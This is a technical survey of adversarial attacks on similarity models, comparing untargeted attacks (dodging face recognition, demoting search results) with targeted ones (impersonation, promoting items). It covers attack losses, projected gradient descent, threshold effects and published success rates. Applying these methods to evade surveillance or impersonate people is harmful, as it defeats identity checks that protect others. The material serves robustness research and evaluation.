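# Targeted and Untargeted Adversarial Attacks on Similarity and Metric-Learning Models

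## Similarity models and the two goals of an attack

A similarity model turns each input into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and treats two inputs as alike when their embeddings are close together. Such models check whether two photographs show the same person, find a product from a picture of it, compare signatures, and recognise pieces of compiled software that come from the same source code. Like other neural networks, they are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can move its embedding a long way.

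In an untargeted attack, the altered input (the source) has to stop matching what it should match, and it can match anything else afterwards. In a targeted attack, the source has to match one thing that the attacker chose beforehand (the target). An untargeted attack is enough for someone who wants a surveillance system to lose track of them, but unlocking a stranger's laptop with their own face would take a targeted one. Targeted attacks usually succeed less often, by a margin that depends on the model, the attacker's knowledge of it and how the experimenters define success.

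### Embeddings and metric learning

We write f(x) for the embedding of an input x. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them. Many systems rescale every embedding to length 1, which places them all on a sphere. Each measure then determines the other, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine. The squared distance ranges from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones.

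Metric learning is the training that makes these distances meaningful. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a face model at Google with the triplet loss, which is now in wide use. Each training step takes three photographs: an anchor, a positive (the same person again) and a negative (somebody else). With d² for squared distance, the loss is

loss = max(0, d²(anchor, positive) − d²(anchor, negative) + margin)

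and training adjusts the network to make it smaller. FaceNet's margin is 0.2. Its embeddings have 128 numbers, but two are enough for an example. Put the anchor at (1, 0), the positive at (0.8, 0.6) and the negative at (0.75, −0.66). The squared distances from the anchor are 0.4 and 0.5, so the positive is already the nearer of the two. The loss is still 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1, because a lead of 0.1 falls short of the margin. If training moves the negative to (0.6, −0.8), its squared distance grows to 0.8 and the loss drops to zero. From then on this triplet contributes nothing to training, which is why Schroff and colleagues searched each batch for triplets that still broke the rule. The contrastive loss, an older method, works on pairs: it pulls two inputs together if they share a label and pushes them apart if they don't.

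A model trained this way can handle people it never saw in training, since the system only has to store an embedding for each new person. An attacker can also target the distances between embeddings directly. An attack on an ordinary classifier pushes an image across the boundary between two classes, which may leave its distances to other images largely unchanged. In *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches on a system that finds the same pedestrian across several cameras. Mean average precision, which is high when the true matches rank near the top of the results, was 77.5 on clean images. A classifier-style attack reduced it to 52.9, and the same gradient method applied to the distance reduced it to 0.4.

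### From a score to a decision

A similarity score decides nothing until the system applies a rule to it, and three rules are common.

Verification counts two inputs as the same if their similarity reaches a match threshold, τ. In FaceNet's illustration, a squared-distance threshold of 1.1, equivalent to a cosine of 0.45, separates every pair correctly. The best threshold varies between models. In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) set the best threshold for each of 15 face models on one standard collection of photographs, and these ranged from 1.083 to 1.683 in squared distance, or from 0.46 down to 0.16 in cosine. A cosine similarity of 0.3 is therefore a match on some of these models but not on others. Operators often choose τ by the false-accept rate, the share of different-person pairs wrongly accepted. Raising τ lowers that rate but rejects more genuine pairs.

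A retrieval system sorts candidates by their distance from a query and returns the nearest first, without applying a threshold. As Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, a candidate's rank therefore depends on all the other candidates as well as its own distance from the query. For example, a candidate with a cosine similarity of 0.3 ranks first if no other candidate exceeds 0.2.

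Nearest-neighbour classification labels a new input by comparing it with stored labelled examples. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) use the simplest form, which gives the input the label of the single closest example.

### The two goals in formal terms

Let x be the source and δ the change that the attacker adds to it. The perturbation budget ε limits that change: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. For images, ‖δ‖ is most often the largest change to any one pixel. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 5 lets a pixel of value 120 end up anywhere between 115 and 125. Write s for cosine similarity, r for a reference that x truly matches, and t for the target. The conditions for success are then:

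| Decision rule | Untargeted attack succeeds if | Targeted attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Match threshold | s(x + δ, r) < τ | s(x + δ, t) ≥ τ |
| Ranking, top K results | x + δ falls below place K for a query it truly matches | x + δ reaches place K or better for the target query |
| Nearest labelled neighbour | label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) | label(x + δ) = t |

Both goals have variants in the literature. Zhou and colleagues drop the cut-off K and make the rank as high or as low as the budget allows. They also consider attacks that alter the query instead of a candidate. Panum and colleagues look for the smallest δ that meets the condition, whereas Yang and colleagues fix ε and change the distance as much as possible.

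The rules differ in how the two goals relate. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, an input that takes the target's label loses its own, so every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The same is true of ordinary classifiers. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) writes both goals for a classifier as a single problem with a set of acceptable labels, which contains only the target in a targeted attack and every label except the true one in an untargeted attack. With a thousand labels, a targeted attack has one acceptable label and an untargeted attack has 999.

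A match threshold gives no such guarantee, because the system judges each pair separately. Suppose two strangers have orthogonal embeddings, and an altered photograph of one of them has an embedding halfway between the two. Its cosine similarity with each is about 0.71. At a threshold of 0.45 it matches both people, so the targeted attack succeeds and the untargeted attack fails. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) cites earlier experiments on face models in which the altered photograph matched the target and still matched its owner. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) likewise finds that privacy tools built to make a face match someone else give only weak protection against recognition of the real person. In verification, therefore, neither the targeted nor the untargeted success rate can substitute for the other.

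The terms for the two goals vary by field. Research on faces calls the untargeted attack dodging and the targeted attack impersonation, and *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explicitly equates the terms. Research on retrieval refers to lowering and raising a rank. These terms match untargeted and targeted less closely, because Zhou and colleagues distinguish attacks that only spoil the top results from attacks that aim for a specific ranking, and lowering the rank of one chosen item is already a specific goal. For compiled software, *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) uses the terms targeted and untargeted. The untargeted attacker lowers a function's similarity to other compiled versions of the same function, and the targeted attacker raises its similarity to a chosen set of functions. The altered function must still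 do the same thing, a constraint that replaces the pixel budget used for images.

### Projected gradient descent on a pair of images

An attacker who can compute the model's gradients usually searches for δ with projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update as

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇L(x_now)) )

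The attacker wants to increase L. The gradient ∇L shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise L. The attacker changes each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises L, then applies the projection Π to bring any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. The attacker then repeats these steps.

Only L depends on the goal in this procedure. For an untargeted attack, L is the squared distance between the source and its true match. For a targeted attack, L is minus the squared distance between the source and the target. Bai and colleagues illustrate both with one photograph of a pedestrian as the query and two photographs from the collection as sources. One source shows the same person, and increasing the distance lowers its similarity to the query from 0.829 to 0.105. The other shows a different person, and decreasing the distance raises its similarity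 from 0.120 to 0.803. Because the sign in L is reversed, if brightening a pixel moves a source's embedding away from the query, the untargeted attack brightens that pixel and the targeted attack darkens it.

At a threshold of 0.3, for example, both attacks would have succeeded by a clear margin. To reach that threshold, the untargeted attack had to change the similarity by 0.53 and the targeted attack by only 0.18. The size of the required change is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, because a targeted attack gains only from movement towards one particular point.

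Tests of privacy filters often compare an altered photograph with its own unaltered original. The two are identical at the start of the attack, so the distance between them and the gradient of its square are both zero, and the attack cannot progress without a small random first step. Mądry and colleagues used random starts for a different purpose, to test how much an attack's result depends on luck. They restarted the search up to 100,000 times per image, on several classifiers for two standard image collections, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjecture that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers and an untargeted loss, so it may not carry over to the search for one chosen point in an embedding space, and a targeted attack may sometimes fail because the search was poor.

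### What the attacker can see

Computing gradients requires full access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. For the attacks considered here, knowing the model's parameters is enough, since the gradients can be computed from them. Such an attacker is seldom realistic, but the experiment shows how badly the model can fail.

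With query access, the attacker submits inputs and sees only the model's output, which may be a score, a yes or no, or a list of results. NIST counts this as a black-box attack, the most practical kind because it uses the same interface as ordinary users. The attack can take many queries because the attacker has to work out from the outputs which changes help.

A transfer attack avoids the queries. The attacker computes the altered input on a surrogate, a model they have full access to, and then tries it on the victim. This can be much less effective than attacking the victim directly. When Bai and colleagues attacked one of their pedestrian models directly, its score fell from 77.5 to 0.4. When they used the same method to compute the altered images on each of three other models, the score fell only to between 25 and 39.

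NIST calls an attack gray-box when the attacker has partial knowledge of the system. How much that knowledge helps depends on what the attacker knows. Tong and colleagues simulated stickers on the cheeks and forehead to make a face classifier built on the FaceNet architecture misidentify people. The attack succeeded in 92% of cases when the attacker knew the network's architecture, and in 1% when the attacker knew only its training data.

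In *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce the accuracy of a system that compares handwritten ballot marks from 95.4% to 38.6%. They describe the live phase of their attack as black-box because by then a small generator network produces each alteration in one pass and needs nothing from the victim model. But they trained that generator on the victim's embeddings and gradients, so the result belongs with the full-access experiments.

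### What a fair comparison requires

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated condition. To compare targeted and untargeted attacks, an experimenter has to hold constant the model, how images reach it, the budget, the computing effort and the strictness of the condition. Few published pairs of success rates fully meet this standard.

Strictness causes the most trouble in verification, because dodging succeeds when the score is below the threshold and impersonation succeeds when it is above. Parlayıcı and colleagues found four thresholds that face-privacy papers had copied from one another since 2021. For one model, MobileFace, the copied threshold is 0.302, but they got 0.402 when they recalibrated it on whole photographs so that 1% of different-person pairs would pass. An altered photograph that scores 0.35 is therefore a successful impersonation but a failed dodge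 under the copied threshold, and the reverse under the recalibrated one. Across the four models, the copied thresholds let through 2.3% to 5.4% of different-person pairs on whole photographs, instead of the intended 1%. With corrected thresholds, the success rates of two impersonation methods that the team re-ran fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%. A threshold that is too low raises the measured success rate of targeted attacks and lowers that of untargeted ones, which makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

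Thresholds differ even among careful studies. In their verification tests, Tong and colleagues accept 0.1% of different-person pairs and Parlayıcı and colleagues accept 1%, while Yang and colleagues use whichever threshold gives the best accuracy. In retrieval, the two goals can have unequal tests within a single study. An untargeted attack that only has to move the right answer out of first place has an easier task than a targeted attack that has to bring its source into first place.

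The budget affects how two goals compare, because success rates flatten out near 0% and 100%. In one series of dodging tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, the same attack succeeded 3.2% of the time at a budget of 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale), 59.6% at 16 and 96.3% at 32. Two goals of quite different difficulty can therefore have similar success rates when the budget is very small or very large, so Yang and colleagues plot success against the whole range of budgets. How an image is processed before it reaches the model can matter as much as the budget. Parlayıcı and colleagues took altered photographs that had achieved 54.8% dodging success and ran the same files through the steps a deployed system would use to find, straighten and crop the face, which reduced success to 24.4%.

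It is hard to equalise the effort behind different attacks. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested 102 attacks on image classifiers, allowing each the same maximum number of passes through the network. They scored each attack by how close it came, across all perturbation budgets, to the best result from any attack. One well-known attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Results for a targeted attack from one library and an untargeted attack from another could differ because of these details alone. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for such experiments, calls for reporting every attack setting, along with the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

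Targeted attacks also require a choice of target. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) attacks image classifiers once with the label most similar in meaning to the true one as the target and once with the least similar. For each target, it reports separately how often the model errs at all and how often it gives the target label. An attacker who can pick the most convenient of a thousand identities has a different task from one who must target a particular person, and readers cannot tell from a single targeted success rate which task the experimenters tested.

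## Theory: what embedding geometry predicts for each goal

The nearest-neighbour rule allows an exact statement about how much the choice of target matters. Take the version of both attacks that Panum and colleagues use, in which the attacker looks for the smallest δ that succeeds. Write D(t) for the size of the smallest change that gives the source the label t, and y for the label it has before the attack. Then

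smallest untargeted change = the minimum of D(t) over all labels t ≠ y

Every targeted success under this rule is also an untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted change cannot be larger than any D(t). Conversely, a change that removes y must replace it with another label, which makes it a targeted success for that label. The smallest untargeted change therefore cannot be smaller than the smallest D(t) either.

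Causing one specific wrong label is never easier than causing any wrong label at all. Because this is true for every source, the success rate of targeted attacks over a whole collection cannot exceed that of untargeted attacks. This assumes that both attacks face the same model, stored examples and budget, and that the attacker finds a successful change whenever one exists.

### Easiest, average and hardest targets

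Suppose a source has three possible wrong labels, and reaching them takes changes of size 2, 5 and 9. An untargeted attack needs a budget of 2, the same as an attack on the easiest target. With a budget of 4, the untargeted attack succeeds, the attack on the hardest target fails, and an attack on a target drawn at random succeeds one time in three.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured this spread on image classifiers. They placed no limit on the size of the change, so their attacks reached every target, and recorded how much each image had to change. The table gives the mean Euclidean distance, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

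| Images | Classes | Easiest target | Average target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The average target was 1.3 times as far away as the easiest on MNIST and three times as far on ImageNet. Part of that difference may be because ImageNet has more classes, which gives the attacker more chances of a close one, but the networks also differed. The ImageNet extremes are approximate because Carlini and Wagner tried 100 random classes per image instead of all classes. The ratio also depends on how the change is measured. On ImageNet, the easiest target took 48 altered pixels, the average 410 and the hardest 5,200. When they measured the largest change to any one pixel instead, the figures were 0.004, 0.006 and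 0.01.

*Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) describes a dispute over which kind of attack is stronger, and these distinctions settle most of it. Carlini and Wagner consider targeted attacks more powerful, because an attacker who can reach any chosen label can also produce an error of any sort. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) calls targeted attacks "much weaker". It reports on a contest in which entrants attacked classifiers they had never seen, and the best untargeted entry scored 0.78 out of 1 while the best targeted entry scored 0.40. The inequality is compatible with both views, because Carlini and Wagner rank attacks by what a success achieves and the competition report ranks them by how often they succeed.

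In the chapter by Kurakin and colleagues, an attack's worst score is its score against the defence that resisted it best. Every targeted entry in the contest scored zero on this measure, so each met at least one defence it never beat. Lindqvist takes the contest to have shown that even attacks on "worst-case" targets are weaker, as if "worst" meant the hardest target class, but the contest did not compare easy and hard target classes.

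Lindqvist also ran a test with random targets on a small CIFAR-10 network that was 84.3% accurate on clean images. Untargeted projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 10.9% and the targeted version reduced it to 44.9%, the order the inequality predicts. With Carlini and Wagner's method, however, the untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 8.5% and the targeted attack only to 84.0%. Distance to the targets probably does not explain the targeted attack's failure, since Carlini and Wagner reached every target on a comparable network. Lindqvist's targeted search probably missed alterations that would have reached the targets.

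### When aiming at targets improves an untargeted attack

The inequality concerns which alterations exist, but a search can fail to find them. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single input number and three classes, in which the budget lets the attacker reach only one of the two wrong classes. The usual untargeted search raises the score of whichever wrong class is currently ahead. If it starts on the wrong side of the source, it moves towards the unreachable class and gets stuck. With two random starts it succeeds 75% of the time, while a search that uses one start to target each wrong class always succeeds.

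Gowal and colleagues then drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. The usual search with two starts succeeded on 96.2% of the inputs that an attacker could alter successfully, and on 92.4% of those with only one wrong class within reach. They prove that, for linear models, trying every class in turn finds the best untargeted attack if the set of allowed changes is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points).

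The proof extends to nearest-neighbour labels in one special case. For an embedding f and two stored examples a and b,

‖f − a‖² − ‖f − b‖² = 2f·(b − a) + a constant

so the comparison between two stored examples is linear in the embedding. If the embedding were itself linear in the pixels over the allowed changes, the theorem would apply with each stored example in the role of a class. Deep networks are only roughly linear over small changes, and rescaling embeddings to length 1 adds a further bend. For deep classifiers Gowal and colleagues can build examples that favour either search.

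In practice, the class-by-class search usually does better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared an untargeted attack with five random starts against the same attack aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Both versions counted any error as a success. On three photograph datasets, the class-by-class version found more errors on 35 of 36 defended models, and on one of them it reduced accuracy to 35.9%, compared with 48.4% for the untargeted version. With a second attack method, it did better on 29 of 32 models. On handwritten digits, the untargeted version usually did better. These results are consistent with the inequality, because trying nine targets in turn is one way to carry out an untargeted attack. However, a weak untargeted search can make the measured gap between the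 two goals smaller than the true gap.

### Why a match threshold breaks the inequality

The first half of the proof fails under a match threshold, because one embedding can match both the target and the source's own reference. Each reference has a match region containing every embedding within an angle of arccos τ of it. The match regions of two references separated by an angle φ overlap when φ ≤ 2 × arccos τ. The embedding halfway between two strangers, described in the previous section, lies in such an overlap.

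Some work on systems that use thresholds still assumes that a targeted success includes an untargeted one. In *Attacking the First-Principle*, Sauger, Marion and colleagues (2026) write that a targeted success "trivially induces" an untargeted one in models that compare compiled functions. This is true by definition under their success condition, which requires the altered function to match the target and fail to match the original. If the condition required only a match with the target, the claim could be false, because the altered function might match both. The assumption can also fail for ranked results, because one item can appear in the top ten for two different queries.

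Angles show how the threshold τ changes the relative difficulty of the two goals. In this example, all embeddings have length 1, the source starts exactly on its own reference, and the target is at 90° to it, as two unrelated embeddings roughly are in a high-dimensional space. An embedding matches a reference when it is within arccos τ of it, so the source has to turn through arccos τ to leave its own match region and 90° − arccos τ to reach the target's.

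| Threshold τ | Turn needed to match the target | Turn needed to leave the source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 72.5° |
| 0.707 | 45° | 45° |
| 0.8 | 53.1° | 36.9° |

At τ = 0.3 the targeted attack needs a much smaller turn than the untargeted attack, and at τ = 0.8 it needs a larger one. The order reverses at τ = 0.707, the cosine of 45 degrees, where the two match regions stop overlapping. Above that threshold no embedding can match both references, so every targeted success is again an untargeted one. Face systems use thresholds far below 0.707. At the thresholds that Yang and colleagues found best (cosines of 0.16 to 0.46), the embedding in the example must turn 9 to 27 degrees to match the target and 63 to 81 degrees to stop matching the source.

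That difference is smaller in practice because the embedding of a new photograph of a person seldom coincides exactly with the stored reference. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, they are 53.1 degrees apart, and at τ = 0.3 the photograph stops matching once its embedding moves another 19.4 degrees directly away from the reference.

The two goals also differ in how much direction matters. An untargeted attack succeeds with a turn of 72.5 degrees away from the reference in any direction, whereas a turn of 17.5 degrees is enough to match the target only if the embedding moves directly toward it. After a turn of α degrees on a heading that is ω degrees off course, the cosine with the target is sin α × cos ω. A heading 60 degrees off therefore needs a turn of 36.9 degrees to reach 0.3, and a heading more than 72.5 degrees off cannot reach 0.3 at all.

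### How much of the sphere counts as a match

The importance of direction grows with the number of dimensions. For a uniformly random point on a sphere in d dimensions, the chance of a cosine of at least τ with a given target is

share = ½ × I(1 − τ²; (d − 1)/2, ½)

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function in statistics. At τ = 0.3 the share is about 3 in 10,000 for 128 dimensions and about 2 in a trillion for 512. A random embedding in 512 dimensions would thus almost certainly fail to match the source and almost certainly fail to match the target. Even with a million stored faces, its chance of matching any of them would be at most about 2 in a million. Undirected movement can therefore achieve an untargeted goal if it carries the embedding far enough, but it has practically no chance of achieving a targeted one.

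Work on classifiers supports this. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) describes an attack that uses only the label a model returns. It needs a starting image that the model already gives the wanted label, and adding random noise to an image almost never produces one specific label. For targeted attacks, the method therefore starts from a real image of the target class and works back towards the source image.

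Real embeddings do not spread evenly over the sphere, so the calculation overstates how isolated a target is from other natural inputs. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured a 1% false-match rate at a threshold of about 0.40. Evenly spread embeddings would have that rate in about 32 dimensions and almost no false matches in 512.

The share also doesn't measure how hard the target is to reach with gradients. In the example, the edge of the target's match region is only 17.5 degrees away in any number of dimensions, and the gradient points the attacker towards it. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) prove a local version of this in *The Odds are Odd*. An attacker who wants a particular change in a network's internal features can use the network's derivatives to convert it into a change of pixels. If the resulting change in the features points at least partly in the wanted direction, a small enough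 step brings the features closer to the goal. The theorem guarantees this initial progress, but not that the attacker will reach the goal, because the derivatives change along the way.

### What high dimension does to the distance

Other theory turns a region's share of the input space into a distance. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, treat an image with n pixel values as a point in a cube with n dimensions, where each value runs from 0 to 1. In such a cube, almost every point lies close to any region that fills at least half the volume. A target class usually fills less than half. Their proof therefore first widens the class's region until it is large enough for the same argument to apply. If the class fills a share V of the cube, the widening adds a distance of at most

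√( ln(1/V) / π )

to the untargeted distance. This is 1.5 for a class that fills a thousandth of the cube. For comparison, the distance from an all-black to an all-white colour image of 64 × 64 pixels is 111. Because of the logarithm, a share of 2 in a trillion would raise the extra distance only to 2.9. Nobody has shown that the images matching a given face fill that share of the cube, and the figure for the sphere cannot stand in for it. The formula does show that a tiny region need not be a distant one.

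The extra distance does not grow with n, but the distance for a fixed average change per pixel does. A mean squared change of 0.0001, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, is a distance of 1.1 for a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels and 6.9 for one of 400 × 400. An extra distance of 1.5 more than doubles the first and increases the second by about a fifth. In the limit of large n, the theorem implies that aiming at a particular class requires no extra distance in relative terms.

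The theorem rests on two assumptions. Every class must keep at least a fixed share of the cube as n grows, and the photographs of each class must not crowd too densely into a small part of it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the second assumption on three image collections and found that it fails, because the volume each class occupies shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. With their measured values, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of success falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The first assumption is doubtful for a similarity model, because under the nearest-neighbour rule each newly stored person takes space from the others.

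Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Using the most robust classifier they had for each collection and resolution, they compared the mean squared change at which 90% of targeted and untargeted attacks had succeeded. Targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times as much squared change as untargeted ones when averaged over target classes, and 3.0 to 6.5 times as much for the hardest class. Taking square roots, the distances are about 1.5 to 2.0 times as long on average and 1.7 to 2.5 times as long for the hardest class. From the lowest to the highest resolution, the average ratio of squared changes fell from 3.8 to 2.3 for seeds and from 3.6 to 2.6 for food. For AI-generated pictures sorted by generator, it fell from 3.5 to 2.3, then rose to 3.9, which they attribute to numerical noise in very small changes. The classifiers had between 10 and 30 classes, far fewer than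 the number of people in a typical face database.

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, also conclude that targeted attacks should be feasible. They use a geometric argument to predict that, for a network that distinguishes m classes, changing roughly m input values is enough for a targeted attack, however deep the network is. Carlini and Wagner's counts of changed pixels for average targets are of that order, at 16 and 13 on the datasets with ten classes and 410 on the one with a thousand.

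### The reachable ellipsoid

None of these results explains why one target should be harder than another at the same angle. Part of the answer lies in how strongly the network responds to changes in different directions. For a small change δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

where J, the Jacobian, is the table of derivatives of each embedding coordinate with respect to each pixel. Linear algebra splits J into pairs of directions. A change of size 1 in the i-th input direction moves the embedding by σᵢ in the i-th embedding direction, uᵢ. The σᵢ are the singular values of J. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε, the embeddings within reach form an ellipsoid around f(x), with half-axes of length εσᵢ.

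An untargeted attacker can use the longest axis, whereas a targeted attacker has to go where the target is. If g is the direction of the target, the furthest that the embedding can move exactly along g is

ε / √( Σ (g·uᵢ)² / σᵢ² )

For example, take two directions with singular values of 10 and 1, and ε = 0.1. The embedding can move 1.0 along the long axis and 0.1 along the short one. At 45 degrees to both, it can move only about 0.14, because moving along the short axis uses nearly all of the budget.

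The attacker can often do better by not moving in a straight line. The greatest progress towards the target, if the embedding may drift sideways as well, is

ε × √( Σ σᵢ² (g·uᵢ)² )

| Direction of the target | Movement exactly towards it | Greatest progress, with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Along the long axis | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| At 45° | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Along the short axis | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Whether drift matters depends on how close a match the system requires. For a target at a distance of 1.0 on the 45-degree line, moving straight towards it leaves a gap of 0.86, while moving to the nearest point of the ellipsoid leaves 0.63. If the system accepts embeddings within 0.7 of the target, only the attack that drifts succeeds. If it accepts only those within 0.5, both fail, even though an untargeted attacker can still move the embedding by 1.0. A stricter threshold therefore makes the short axes matter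 more.

The difference between the goals comes from the spread of the singular values. If they were all equal, the ellipsoid would be a ball, and an attacker could move the embedding equally far in every direction. If one of 512 singular values were 10 and the rest 1, typical (root-mean-square) progress towards a randomly placed target would be about 11% of what the untargeted attacker achieves with the same budget. Real targets may lie nearer the long axes than random points do, since training makes a network sensitive to the differences between people. *JIVE* (2026), a study of image generators, found that the singular values of two models fell rapidly. It also found that random changes to the generator's input barely altered the final image, because most of a random change falls on directions with small singular values.

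An untargeted attacker can find the long axis by following the gradient. In the linear approximation, the gradient of the squared distance moved is 2JᵀJδ, and each multiplication by JᵀJ scales a component of δ by its squared singular value. With singular values of 10 and 1, each multiplication increases the ratio of the long-axis component to the short-axis component by a factor of 100. After a random first step, the perturbation soon points almost entirely along the long axis.

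Published work supports this picture for small changes. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) makes the same distinction, in networks that predict brain responses, between the change that most shifts the output as a whole and the change that most shifts a single chosen output. It uses the singular directions to study local sensitivity, not to predict attack strength. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) measured the alignment between adversarial changes and a classifier's dominant singular direction. Across 2,000 test images, the alignment weakened as the perturbation budget grew, as expected when the linear approximation breaks down.

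The ellipsoid also depends on measuring δ by its Euclidean length. Limiting the change to each pixel, which is more common for images, produces a shape with flat faces and corners instead. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) uses generalised singular vectors for other measures, and examines how the largest generalised singular value relates to the share of images on which a single fixed change can fool the model. These quantities are all specific to one model, and another model's gradients can point in different directions, which matters for transfer attacks.

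We can roughly estimate the budget for each goal by combining the ellipsoid with the earlier angles. We keep the singular values of 10 and 1, treat the required turn (in radians) as the distance to cover, and assume the Jacobian stays constant over that distance. Both targets are at 90 degrees to the source, one along the long axis and the other along the short axis.

| Goal | Budget needed at τ = 0.3 | Budget needed at τ = 0.8 |
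|---|---|---|
| Leave the source | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Match the target on the long axis | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Match the target on the short axis | 0.30 | 0.93 |

At the lower threshold, an attack on a well-placed target needs less than a quarter of the untargeted attack's budget, while an attack on a badly placed one needs more than twice that budget. At the higher threshold, both targeted attacks need a larger budget than the untargeted one. A real network's Jacobian would change considerably over turns this large, so the table shows how the order of difficulty can vary but does not predict actual budgets.

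## Full-access experiments on image ranking models

An attack on a ranking system changes an image's rank by moving it closer to a query, or further from it, than other images are. In these experiments, the targeted goal is to raise an image's rank for a chosen query, and the untargeted goal is to lower its rank for queries that it closely resembles. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) wrote both goals as the same kind of objective and tested them with full access to the model. Zhou and colleagues extended the work a year later with more datasets and a stronger defence.

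### From a rank to a loss

In a candidate attack, the attacker alters an image in the collection, as a seller might alter a product photograph to place it higher in search results. The rank itself gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because it is a whole number that stays constant until the image overtakes another one. Zhou and colleagues therefore break the goal down into comparisons. To raise a source c for a query q, the attacker wants c to be closer to q than every other image x is. Each comparison that fails adds to the loss:

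raising loss = Σ max(0, d(q, c + δ) − d(q, x))

The sum runs over all the other images and, if there are several queries, over all of those too. Each term is a triplet loss without the margin, with the query as the anchor, the source as the positive and x as the negative. Reversing the signs gives the loss for the opposite goal:

lowering loss = Σ max(0, d(q, x) − d(q, c + δ))

In both cases, the attacker uses projected gradient descent to make the loss smaller.

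Suppose three other images lie at distances of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 from the query, and the source lies at 1.2. The raising loss is 0.7 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.0. If the attack brings the source to 0.8, it overtakes one image and the loss falls to 0.3. With the source at its original distance of 1.2, the lowering loss is 0.1, because only one image is further from the query, at 1.3.

With a single query, the other images affect only when the search stops. The attack doesn't change them, so every unmet comparison has the same gradient as the distance d(q, c + δ). Projected gradient descent uses only the gradient's sign, which doesn't depend on the number of unmet comparisons, so the attack takes the same steps as the attack by Bai and colleagues on the distance between two photographs. With several queries, each query's gradient is weighted by its number of unmet comparisons, so the attack concentrates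 on the queries for which the source still has the most images to pass.

### What the percentiles measure

Both papers report ranks as percentiles, with 0 at the top of the list and 100 at the bottom. For raising attacks, the experimenters draw queries at random, so the source starts near 50 on average and the attacker aims for 0. For lowering attacks, they draw queries from the 1% of images closest to the source, reasoning that an attacker would want to demote an image that already ranks high. The source starts near 0 and the attacker aims for 100. The raw figures for the two attacks are not comparable, because a raising attack can move a source by at most about 50 points on average, while a lowering attack can move it by almost 100.

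Dividing each movement by the largest possible movement makes the comparison fairer. The table gives these ratios for the 2020 results on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing in ten classes, with one query per attack. Budgets are on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

| Budget | Rank after raising (from 50) | Share of the way to the top | Rank after lowering (from 1.9) | Share of the way to the bottom |
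|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 36.6 | 27% | 5.6 | 4% |
| 7.7 | 19.7 | 61% | 15.5 | 14% |
| 25.5 | 3.7 | 93% | 87.2 | 87% |
| 76.5 | 1.3 | 97% | 100.0 | 100% |

At small budgets, the targeted attack covers far more of its range than the untargeted one. This doesn't show that the targeted goal is easier, because images are unevenly spaced along the ranking. A source in the middle of the list probably has many others at almost the same distance from the query, so a small movement takes it past many of them. A source near the top is among images of its own class, which make up about a tenth of this collection, and it has to leave that class before it can fall behind the other nine tenths. Most sources seem to do so between the second and third budgets, where the untargeted result jumps from 15.5 to 87.2.

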